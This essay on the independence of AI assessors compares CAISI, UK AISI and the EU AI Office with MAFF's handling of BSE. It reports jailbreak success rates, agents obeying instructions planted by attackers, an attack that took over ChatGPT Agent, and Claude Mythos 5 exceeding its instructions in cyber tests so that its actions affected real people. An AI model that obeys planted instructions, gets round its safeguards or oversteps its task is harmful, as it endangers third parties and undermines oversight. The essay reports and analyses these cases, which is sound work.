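Self-interest is easier to see when the companies warn about cheap rivals. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot take it back or control how people use it. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is good at breaking into software. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Brockman responded within days by warning about open-weight models of this kind. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced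 cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Anthropic's own model, Claude, with its safeguards on.

This message combines alarm about a competitor with reassurance about the company's own product, and it may be entirely accurate. CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier and, as Fasano and colleagues report, ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They also acknowledge that its abilities can help defenders. The reassurance has less outside support, since Anthropic itself ran the attacks on Claude. They say GLM-5.3 lacks "meaningful" safeguards, yet Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. That may not have been enough, because anyone who downloads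 an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards.

The best evidence about sincerity would be what people inside the companies say when they are not lobbying. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They took the danger as seriously as their executives had, and named human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI systems. But they also wrote that the companies had not made public a good deal of what they knew about the risks of their own systems, and had only weak obligations to share it with governments. All thirteen, six of whom signed anonymously, asked the companies not to enforce agreements that stop staff from criticising them over such risks.

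The letter gives some support to the view that the warnings are sincere, since former employees had no reason to advertise the companies' products. It also makes the comparison with tobacco stronger than the executives' speeches do, because it accuses the companies of withholding what they know. But it is much weaker evidence of concealment than Teague's memo. Thirteen people, most of whom had left, cannot speak for everyone at these companies, and they did not identify a model that a company privately thought more dangerous than it admitted. If there were such a model, a general warning about AI would not make up for calm public statements about that model.

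On this evidence, Anthropic's lobbying fits sincere warning better than a plan to impose costs on start-ups, though its warnings about Chinese models also help it commercially. OpenAI's record looks more like general alarm combined with a preference for light rules. Neither record gives an assessor reason to take a company's warning at face value. Courts give extra weight to statements that harm the speaker, and a company does not harm itself by warning that a rival's free model is dangerous.

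### What CAISI publishes about Chinese and American models

A public body can do the same by running accurate tests on a slanted choice of subjects. CAISI is the obvious one to check, because it tests both American and Chinese models and published at least six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026.

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, which words requests to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious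 instructions planted by an attacker. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), the software developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation a political attack disguised as science and noted that it had found no backdoor or spyware. Lutnick's statement gave critics substantial grounds for complaint. The tests themselves are easier to defend, partly because CAISI later published results that did not fit the slogan.

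NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, put a newer DeepSeek model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI pooled results from nine benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam marking that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. CAISI arrived at the eight-month figure by finding an older American model of similar ability, GPT-5.

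DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only about two months, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Someone who picked the tests after seeing the scores could have produced a much larger or smaller gap. CAISI said it had committed to its list beforehand, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

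The findings in NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) were also mixed. No publicly known attack hijacked this model, an earlier version of GLM-5.3, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused to build working software attacks step by step, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and GLM-5.2 would have scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI would have been unlikely to use that prompt if it wanted to make the model look bad. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 performed much like Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

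The safeguard tests are more open to criticism. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any extra filters the companies had added. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without such filters and did not use Z.ai's own service, which might have behaved differently. CAISI explained that this is how a model runs when somebody downloads its open weights, and for that user the comparison is fair. But the American models it lists for these tests were all closed. The results therefore show that a downloaded Chinese model gives less protection than a filtered American one, but not whether the difference comes from the model being Chinese or from its being open. Testing an American open-weight model the same way would have helped to separate the two effects.

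These reports include American models for comparison, and the American scores are often the more alarming ones. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The testers turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most they could do. The strongest of them ran code of their choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 of 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 did so in none. It got through 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. The headline findings were still about Kimi K3. That is understandable, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, but a reader who wanted to know which models could do the most damage would have to work it out from the comparisons.

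CAISI has published much less about American models in their own right. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, issued joint reports with the British institute in 2024 on unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In NIST's incomplete list of AI news, the recent reports on individual models are all about Chinese ones. CAISI does find faults in American products. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found an attack that could take over ChatGPT Agent about half the time, and that OpenAI had fixed the problem within one business day. The public heard about it after the repair, as a story of successful cooperation. More recently, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their new models have credited UK AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with finding none.

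CAISI has the material to publish more. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, on top of those with OpenAI and Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on models. Assessments of three Chinese models came out in the following three months.

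Defenders of the imbalance have several answers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article in Just Security by a former State Department official, argues that the bias runs the other way because researchers abroad have scrutinised American models and given China "a free pass". Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to which UK AISI devoted a separate report. The official also recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Chinese developers disclose little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese releases, nine of which had them by launch. A government test adds more where the developer has published nothing. A columnist at Semafor argues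 instead that findings about American models are better kept private because they may help the government with cyber attack and defence.

These are decent reasons to test Chinese models and publish the results, but they are weaker reasons to tell the public so little about American models, which far more Americans use. A government could withhold the details of an attack and still publish how often a model's safeguards failed.

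CAISI does not seem to be simply trying to make Chinese models look bad, because it would then also have kept reporting on their politics. In December 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* showed that an earlier Moonshot model agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7 per cent in English. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Party, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had since stopped publishing such findings. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of sensitive questions to models for the testing company Vals AI and found mixed results, with one version of GLM-5.3 answering plainly that China violates human rights.

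It is also unclear whether American companies asked for this. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the centre's written mandate is lopsided. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, the centre is to assess the capabilities of both American and "adversary" systems, but to look for security weaknesses and foreign influence arising from the use of adversaries' systems. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised CAISI's research partly because it "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem". The selective publishing is well documented and favours American companies, but the most likely cause is the government's own contest with China.

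### Signs to look for

An outsider can find hidden uncertainty by comparing private papers with public statements, as the Inquiry did. For an AI institute, this means comparing the testers' own assessment of a model with the summary the institute releases. For a company, it means comparing its staff's view of a model it is about to sell with its published account of that same model, not with its speeches about AI in general.

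A body that uses manufactured doubt to stall keeps changing its standard of proof. It asks for more research in general terms, and when the research arrives, it asks for something else. It may also demand strong proof that a product is dangerous while accepting weak proof that it is safe. A body that is honestly unsure can say what result would change its mind, and will usually want someone to run the test.

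Readers cannot detect selective warning from a single report, because every sentence in it may be true. They need a list of all the models a body has tested, showing which results it published. If CAISI released such a list, readers could see whether it had found comparable weaknesses in American models and withheld them, or had not looked for them.

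## Checking which department the assessing body answers to

CAISI publishes mostly about Chinese models, probably because that suits the American government and not because companies asked for it. So it helps to know who an assessor reports to and what else those superiors are responsible for. MAFF's ministers were responsible for both a prosperous farming industry and safe food. The Inquiry found that the ministry had not favoured producers in its policy, but a dual mandate like this can affect officials' work even if nobody decides to favour one side.

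### A dual mandate at work

Suppose a MAFF official in 1989 drafts a paper for the minister proposing a new rule for abattoirs. Colleagues who look after the meat trade add what the rule would cost and how foreign buyers might react, as their job requires. But the permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, manages both the official and these colleagues and has a say in promotions. After a few drafts have come back with questions about cost, the official starts to put the cost first and never writes some proposals down.

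Budgets have a similar effect. When MacGregor asked in 1988 what savings would pay for slaughtering sick cattle, he meant savings from MAFF's budget. If people later fell ill, another department would pay for their hospital treatment.

A minister also hears about some losses much sooner than others. An abattoir owner who stands to lose money next month can ring the ministry, write to an MP and complain through a trade association. Someone who will fall ill in ten years does not yet know to complain. If beef sales fall, the agriculture minister has to explain the drop to Parliament within days.

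Sir Michael Franklin, MAFF's permanent secretary from 1983 to 1987, defended keeping the interests of producers and consumers under one minister. Those interests will sometimes conflict however the government arranges its departments, and Franklin thought a minister responsible for both was well placed to balance them. A ministry that works with farmers every day also knows which rules they can follow. If one department represents only safety and another only farming, each has a reason to exaggerate, and their dispute goes to a Cabinet committee whose members know less about cattle than either department.

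This argument is better than MAFF's reputation might suggest. The BSE record offers it some support, since the Department of Health had a separate minister and no stake in beef, yet its officials were just as reassuring. The weakness is that a single minister strikes the balance in private. Other ministers find out when two departments disagree, because the departments write to each other, but if one ministry settles the matter internally, everyone else sees only the result and cannot tell how much safety it gave up, or for what.

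### The Food Safety Directorate and the Agency that replaced it

MAFF first tried separation inside the ministry. In 1989, after a scare about salmonella in eggs, it moved its food safety work into a new Food Safety Directorate, separate from the divisions that sponsored farming and the food industry. Safety officials now had their own managers, but the directorate still shared a permanent secretary, minister and budget with the sponsoring divisions. This arrangement evidently was not enough, since the officials who handled BSE from then until 1996 worked under it.

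The Food Standards Agency replaced this arrangement in 2000. It is a non-ministerial department, which means that a board, rather than a minister, runs it. The Food Standards Act 1999 made protecting public health and consumers' other interests in food the Agency's main objective, and gave it no duty to promote the food industry. Health ministers appoint the board and answer for the Agency in Parliament, but they can give it orders only in limited circumstances, such as when it has seriously failed to do its job.

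The Agency can carry out its own research, monitor how local councils enforce food law and publish the advice it gives to ministers. It also took over the abattoir inspectors. It cannot make most food law itself, so it recommends rules and ministers decide. The Act requires it to consider the likely costs and benefits of what it does, the size of the risk and any doubts about how reliable the information is. The Agency therefore still does some of the balancing that Franklin thought unavoidable, but it is not responsible for looking after any industry.

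The Food Standards Agency's early conduct differed clearly from MAFF's. The BBC reported that after the Inquiry published its findings, the Agency's first chairman, Sir John Krebs, promised that it would never again withhold vital information about food risks. The agriculture minister told the Commons that Krebs saw no immediate need for new safety measures and would discuss this at a public meeting (Hansard, 2000). MAFF had held no public meetings of that kind.

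The later record is mixed. In 2003 the Agency advised that testing could replace the ban on eating cattle over thirty months old, and ministers made the change in 2005. An independent body can evidently recommend loosening a rule as well as tightening one. In November 2014 the Agency published figures showing how often fresh chicken from each big supermarket carried campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. It had planned to name the supermarkets that summer but postponed doing so.

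In 2010 the new coalition government moved nutrition policy in England from the Food Standards Agency to the Department of Health, and labelling rules unrelated to safety to the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), MAFF's successor. The Agency had been campaigning for traffic-light labels, which use red to mark foods high in fat, sugar or salt, and many large food companies opposed them. Critics saw the transfer as a reward for the industry, while ministers called it a way to cut duplication. The timing is suggestive but falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because nobody has shown that the companies' lobbying caused the transfer.

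The transfer did cause a practical problem. When Irish inspectors found horsemeat in beefburgers in January 2013, the Agency was responsible for the burgers' safety and Defra for policy on whether their contents matched the label. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported that year that the split had confused the people who had to deal with it.

The Agency had some protection because its main objective and its power to publish are set out in an Act, and the coalition changed neither. But ministers could remove whole areas of its work without repealing the Act, and the areas they removed were ones where it had annoyed a powerful industry.

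### Where UK AISI sits now

UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department. Most of the department's work on innovation went to an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, responsibility for UK AISI moved instead to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government.

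The institute's own website has added to the confusion. Its page for the directors' late November letter, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still described UK AISI as part of the abolished department, although ministers had confirmed the move in September. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that they placed the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new unit that combines Number 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. The business ministry got AI growth, investment and infrastructure.

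The new arrangement is an improvement on paper. The old department tested AI models and also tried to attract the companies that made them, much as MAFF had been responsible for both beef safety and beef sales. A different secretary of state is now responsible for attracting AI investment.

The separation is incomplete, though. The Cabinet Office also leads on getting civil servants to use AI, and it has a new AI Taskforce whose job includes using AI to promote growth. One minister, Kanishka Narayan, works for both the Cabinet Office and the business ministry. Both departments issued his October speech on the government's approach to security, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Franklin would have recognised this arrangement, in which the same minister has to care about both AI investment and AI safety.

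The mixing extends to the institute's leaders. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked her for building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data centre construction. She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Holding two such jobs gives the institute's findings a quick route to the Prime Minister, but it also means that someone who helps to judge the models has been working for the success of the government's AI programme.

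Ministers created UK AISI in 2023 without an Act of Parliament to establish it or protect its purpose, and they could rename, move or close it without a vote. It has reported a budget of about £66 million a year, which is large for an AI institute, but ministers decide how much it gets.

Parliament is also less able to question the institute. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet the institute and got no confirmation until September. The delay may be innocent, since Parliament was in recess for part of that time and the department was being broken up. But the committee's job is to scrutinise the business ministry, which does not run the institute.

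### The Anthropic agreement and the research agency's chair

In February 2025, the old department replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, the department said it had signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services.

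These were two separate decisions, and neither shows that Anthropic influenced the institute. A narrower remit may have helped its scientists do better work on weapons and hacking. But the department was now hoping for something from a company whose models its own institute tested. A critical finding about Anthropic would have been awkward for colleagues elsewhere in the department, as a critical finding about beef was for MAFF.

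There is some evidence that the testers kept looking for faults. In a House of Lords exchange reprinted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both. It is unclear from the exchange whether Anthropic fixed the weaknesses before release, but testers who wanted to spare the company would have had little reason to look for them.

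In 2026, Anthropic hired Matt Clifford, who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. He had also advised the Prime Minister on AI and helped to set up UK AISI. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about Clifford's new job, which she called a "global lobbying role". In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she argued that Clifford had a clear conflict of interest because he intended to remain ARIA's chair.

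Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to this and how it would stop commercially valuable information from passing to Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal, which means leaving the room when a particular decision comes up. This last question is probably the hardest. Recusal works for a single grant to Anthropic but much less well for general knowledge of what a public agency's scientists are trying and which ideas look promising, because a chair who has learned this still knows it outside the agency.

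In Clifford's defence, ARIA neither tests Anthropic's models nor regulates the company, and few people in Britain have his experience. A rule against any link with an AI company would exclude most of those who do. But Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders cannot use the Act to find out how the agency manages the conflict. They have to rely on the government's assurances, much as the public had to about the safety of beef.

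### CAISI and the EU AI Office

The American and European bodies both sit in departments that promote industry.

| Body | Parent | What else the parent does | Legal basis | Money | Who appoints its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Leads on AI strategy and on AI in the civil service | No Act of its own | About £66 million a year | Ministers and senior officials |
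| CAISI | NIST, in the US Department of Commerce | Promotes American business and exports | The department created it; Congress did not | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | The Commerce Department |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission's digital directorate-general | Funds and promotes European technology | A Commission decision of January 2024, and the AI Act | About €46.5 million at the start | The Commission |
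| Food Standards Agency | None; health ministers answer for it | Health ministers run health policy | Food Standards Act 1999 | Public money, plus charges to meat plants | Health ministers appoint the board |

CAISI has the most openly commercial mandate. When Lutnick gave it that name in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The Commerce Department told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. MAFF's vets had colleagues elsewhere in the ministry to speak for exports, but CAISI's staff have part of that task themselves. NIST's long reputation for careful measurement gives them some protection against pressure to slant a test, because a slanted test would damage an agency that laboratories around the world rely on, but it protects them less against orders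 about what to publish.

The AI Office looks more like MAFF after 1989. Some of its units enforce the AI Act, while others support European AI research and start-ups, and all of them answer to the same director and commissioner. Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, had previously run the Commission's directorate for AI and digital industry. But unlike the two institutes, the office has legal duties that a commissioner cannot cancel by announcement, and companies and member states can challenge the Commission in court. The Act still lets officials decide much about how strictly to enforce it, and a wish to help European companies would be most likely to affect those decisions.

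Changing the parent department would not remove every pressure of this sort. In a debate on the Inquiry's findings (Hansard, 2001), Nick Brown, then agriculture minister, pointed out that Phillips thought a "culture of deregulation" had made failures to enforce the BSE rules worse. That culture came from the whole government, and an abattoir inspector would have felt it in any ministry. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar criticism of British AI policy in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that the government had concentrated on the benefits for growth, although it had taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security.

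### The *Guardrails for growth* report

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, proposed a much larger change in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the first report from a long inquiry into AI. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the opening hearing in October. MPs heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, then put their evidence to representatives of four leading companies. UK AISI appeared last, alongside senior government officials.

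The committee praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but listed ten gaps around it. Britain has not defined which harms or levels of risk are acceptable. Nobody has a legal power to see models, and no independent party has to verify companies' safety claims. Controls on how companies train, contain and internally use models before release are too weak. Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release, or to report incidents. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's use. The remaining gaps concern compensation for people whom AI harms, protection for whistleblowers, and irreversible releases such as open-weight models.

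To fill these gaps, the committee suggested combining five approaches: specific laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It did not expect any of them to be enough alone.

The committee's scheme separates the regulator's job from UK AISI's. The committee stressed that the institute "is not a regulator" and that its work has depended on voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent. The committee wants the government to protect both. In its view, a government that answers to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept. Scientists would report what a model can do, and somebody with legal powers would decide how to respond.

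The campaign group ControlAI would instead build an independent regulator on UK AISI. That would be quicker, since the institute already has the scientists. But the people who test a model would then also punish its maker, and companies might stop telling them anything they did not have to. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* reports disagreement about timing as well. It says a new regulator may eventually be needed, but safety standards are still immature, and some people would rather wait or give ministers temporary powers.

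The committee argues that safety rules will help the economy because people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and it hopes Britain can sell AI testing services abroad. This may well be true, and it is a good way to persuade a government that wants growth. But an assessor whose purpose is to increase trust has a reason to play down bad news. MAFF's officials also wanted the public to have confidence in beef, and they believed that confidence was justified. The committee does say that trust should depend on managing the risks, and an Act that set up a regulator would need to make managing them the objective, as the Food Standards Act did for food.

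The government has not rejected the report. Governments normally have two months to reply, so its formal response is due in January 2027. Before publication, Narayan (2026) had told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, only that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, went further and set out four principles to a committee of senior MPs: human control at every level; openness about risks and incidents; independent checks on developers, possibly by experts working inside the companies; and AI for good (transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026).

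Byrne told Burnham that these echoed the committee's report, and they do cover incident reporting and independent verification. They leave out compensation, whistleblowers and a British power to stop a model's release. Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation that would continue while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and did not promise legislation. So far the committee has received agreement about aims but very little detail about who would enforce them.

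### What separation might cost

Companies give UK AISI access to their models voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but warns that its work depends on the goodwill of the leading developers. A company may show an unreleased model to scientists who cannot fine it but refuse to show it to a regulator. This is a good reason not to turn the institute into the regulator, but a weaker reason to keep it under ministers who also promote AI, because companies will worry much more about fines than about which minister controls the institute's budget.

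Independence could make recruiting talent easier or harder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI has recruited top technical people even though it pays less than companies do. Some of them may have joined because the institute is close to the Prime Minister and governments listen to it. An independent body could lose that attraction, but Parliament could let it pay more, as ARIA can. Wherever the body sits, people who move between it and the companies would still need rules about what they may do next.

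The strongest argument for keeping the institute close to ministers is that it gains influence. Its directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain about this. He read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and published it. Few independent agencies get a response like that. But the letter supported an announcement that Burnham was about to make, so it shows only that ministers will listen to the institute when its message suits the government. A better test would be a letter that embarrassed ministers, for example by criticising a company that had just agreed to build data centres in Britain.

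The Food Standards Agency's experience suggests that an assessing body at a distance from government risks losing responsibilities. The agency could speak freely about food, but ministers could take work away from it when they disliked the result. The same might happen sooner to an AI institute outside government, because it would depend on ministers for money and on companies for access to models.

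The committee's arrangement, in which the institute keeps testing and another body regulates, avoids some of these losses but would recreate a weakness of the BSE years. Health officials had their own department and minister, but MAFF controlled most of the information about cattle and took sixteen months to tell the Chief Medical Officer about the disease. A British AI regulator that saw only the institute's summaries would be in much the same position. It would need a right to the full test results as soon as they exist, and enough scientists of its own to notice when something is missing.

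## Checking who controls the evidence

A right to see test results does little good if nobody ran the relevant test, or if the people who know about a problem are not free to mention it. The assessment of BSE went wrong at the evidence-gathering stage, before any official had drafted advice. Some of the evidence was in MAFF's own laboratory and some was in the feed trade, but the scientists who advised ministers often had neither.

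### The restrictions of 1987

Pathologists at Weybridge recognised the new disease in November 1986. From December, staff there worked under "strict confidentiality" and could not discuss the disease with outsiders, according to a MAFF scientist whom van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote. The Inquiry found that during the first half of 1987 MAFF also restricted what it told its own vets in the State Veterinary Service.

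This affected the count of cases. A vet who has never heard of a disease will probably blame a cow's trembling on something familiar, such as a lack of magnesium. If 300 cows fall ill each month and only a third of vets know what to look for, MAFF hears of about 100 (the figures are invented). If all vets know what to look for a few months later, reports triple even though the same number of cows are falling ill. The disease looks rare at first and can then seem to surge. MAFF recorded about 1,200 cases in 1987 and the first half of 1988. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think the true number was almost certainly higher, because farmers did not yet have to report the disease.

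Specialists also learned of the disease late. Times Higher Education's *Bad news travelled too slowly* reports that the news took 21 months to reach the government's chief veterinary epidemiologist, apparently counting from the summer of 1985, when a Weybridge pathologist first saw unusual brain damage in a cow. Secrecy can explain only the last few of those months, because for most of that time nobody at the laboratory had realised the disease was new.

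Alan Dickinson, who ran Britain's main research centre for this family of diseases, told the Inquiry that officials had excluded his unit. In Times Higher Education's *'Proof need have taken only a few days'*, he describes a "research shambles" that led him to retire two years early, in September 1987. His grievance is a reason to treat his account with some caution, but it fits the other evidence that MAFF consulted few people that year.

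BSE data remained hard to get after the restrictions ended. The epidemiologist Roy Anderson told the Inquiry that getting parts of the BSE database out of the government laboratory at Weybridge was still a struggle in 1997, after a change of government. In Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'*, he blames the laboratory for this rather than Whitehall. Neither capture by farmers nor fear of panic explains very well why government scientists would keep data from other scientists. They may just have wanted to publish from it first.

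Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report that officials had advised agriculture ministers to get the support of Acheson, the Chief Medical Officer, for leaving sick cattle in the food supply. So MAFF finally told him about BSE in March 1988 because it wanted his backing for a decision it had already made. If he had simply given it, there might have been no Southwood Working Party.

### Questions that the advisers could not answer

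The Working Party asked where the parts of a slaughtered cow went but never got a full answer. Besides beef, cattle remains went into products including gelatine, sausage skins, surgical thread and some vaccines. Machines also stripped the last scraps from backbones, sometimes with pieces of spinal cord attached, and manufacturers put the resulting paste into cheap meat products. Scientists who did not know this could not tell how much nervous tissue people were eating. Ministers did not ban this use of cattle backbones until December 1995.

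Abattoirs, renderers and drug companies each knew their own part of the answer, and nobody seems to have hidden it, but no one in government had put the parts together.

When ministers banned ruminant protein in cattle feed in 1988, they gave companies about five weeks to clear their stocks. The Inquiry found that some companies kept selling the old feed after the deadline, and farmers used up what they had bought. The feed trade knew about these sales when MAFF did not. MAFF had made the rule and had the power to enforce it, but inspectors had no reliable test for ruminant protein in mixed feed until the mid-1990s. The breach became visible only when cattle born after the ban began to fall ill, by which time thousands more cattle had eaten infected feed.

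Advisers' private work also affected what ministers were told. Before the offal ban of 1989, one of the government's own expert advisers told officials in confidence that he had consulted for the pet food industry and had recommended keeping cattle offal out of pet food. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, ministers acted only after this disclosure. A paying client had received clearer advice about protecting pets than the government had about protecting people. Ministers were lucky to learn of this, though the adviser was not necessarily at fault, since a company had asked him a precise question about offal and was free to act on his answer.

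### The terms of pre-deployment access

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues divide audits into three stages: choosing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They compared nine audit systems in industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and the companies' claims were expensive to check. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, companies help to collect the evidence, but only public bodies judge it. They acknowledge that the comparison does not show that these arrangements work better, because they did not measure how effective each one was.

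UK AISI chooses its methods and judges its own results but depends on companies for access to unreleased models. This access is voluntary and began with the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading companies agreed to government testing. By spring 2024, UK AISI had tested one frontier model before its release.

The companies have not always given testers access to their models before release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave it to UK AISI only afterwards, *Time* reported that August. Even when testers get access before release, they often have little time. The British and American institutes cautioned in their December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 that they had worked for a limited period with limited resources. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days.

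It also matters what a company hands over. The defence think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes a model, the trained network itself, from a system, which adds an interface, safety filters and a particular use. To measure the most a model can do, as in the joint study of Kimi K3, testers need the filters off. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, UK AISI has run its cyber tests on models without the companies' cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking requests.

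Some evaluators get deeper access. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with UK AISI and CAISI to find holes in the companies' safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises it. This kind of work needs details of how the safeguards operate, which an outsider using a chatbot would not have.

An institute that relies on pre-deployment testing can miss models that a company never plans to release, much as a food inspector who visits only shops would miss problems in abattoirs. The company may use such a model for months to write code or do research, with fewer safeguards than a public product has.

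### What happens when a tester annoys a company

The full agreements behind UK AISI's access do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether a company may comment on a draft, remove passages or delay a report. In an example from outside government, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. METR had received confidential information for the evaluation, and a company has a fair claim to check that a report doesn't reveal its trade secrets. But a right of approval also lets the company object to a conclusion.

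UK AISI has published at least one finding that must have been uncomfortable for everyone involved. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during cyber tests. The testers had asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. They had turned off its cyber safeguards and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic released this assessment in October alongside a separate one by the institute. The company evidently had advance notice and time to prepare its own account, but readers could compare the two.

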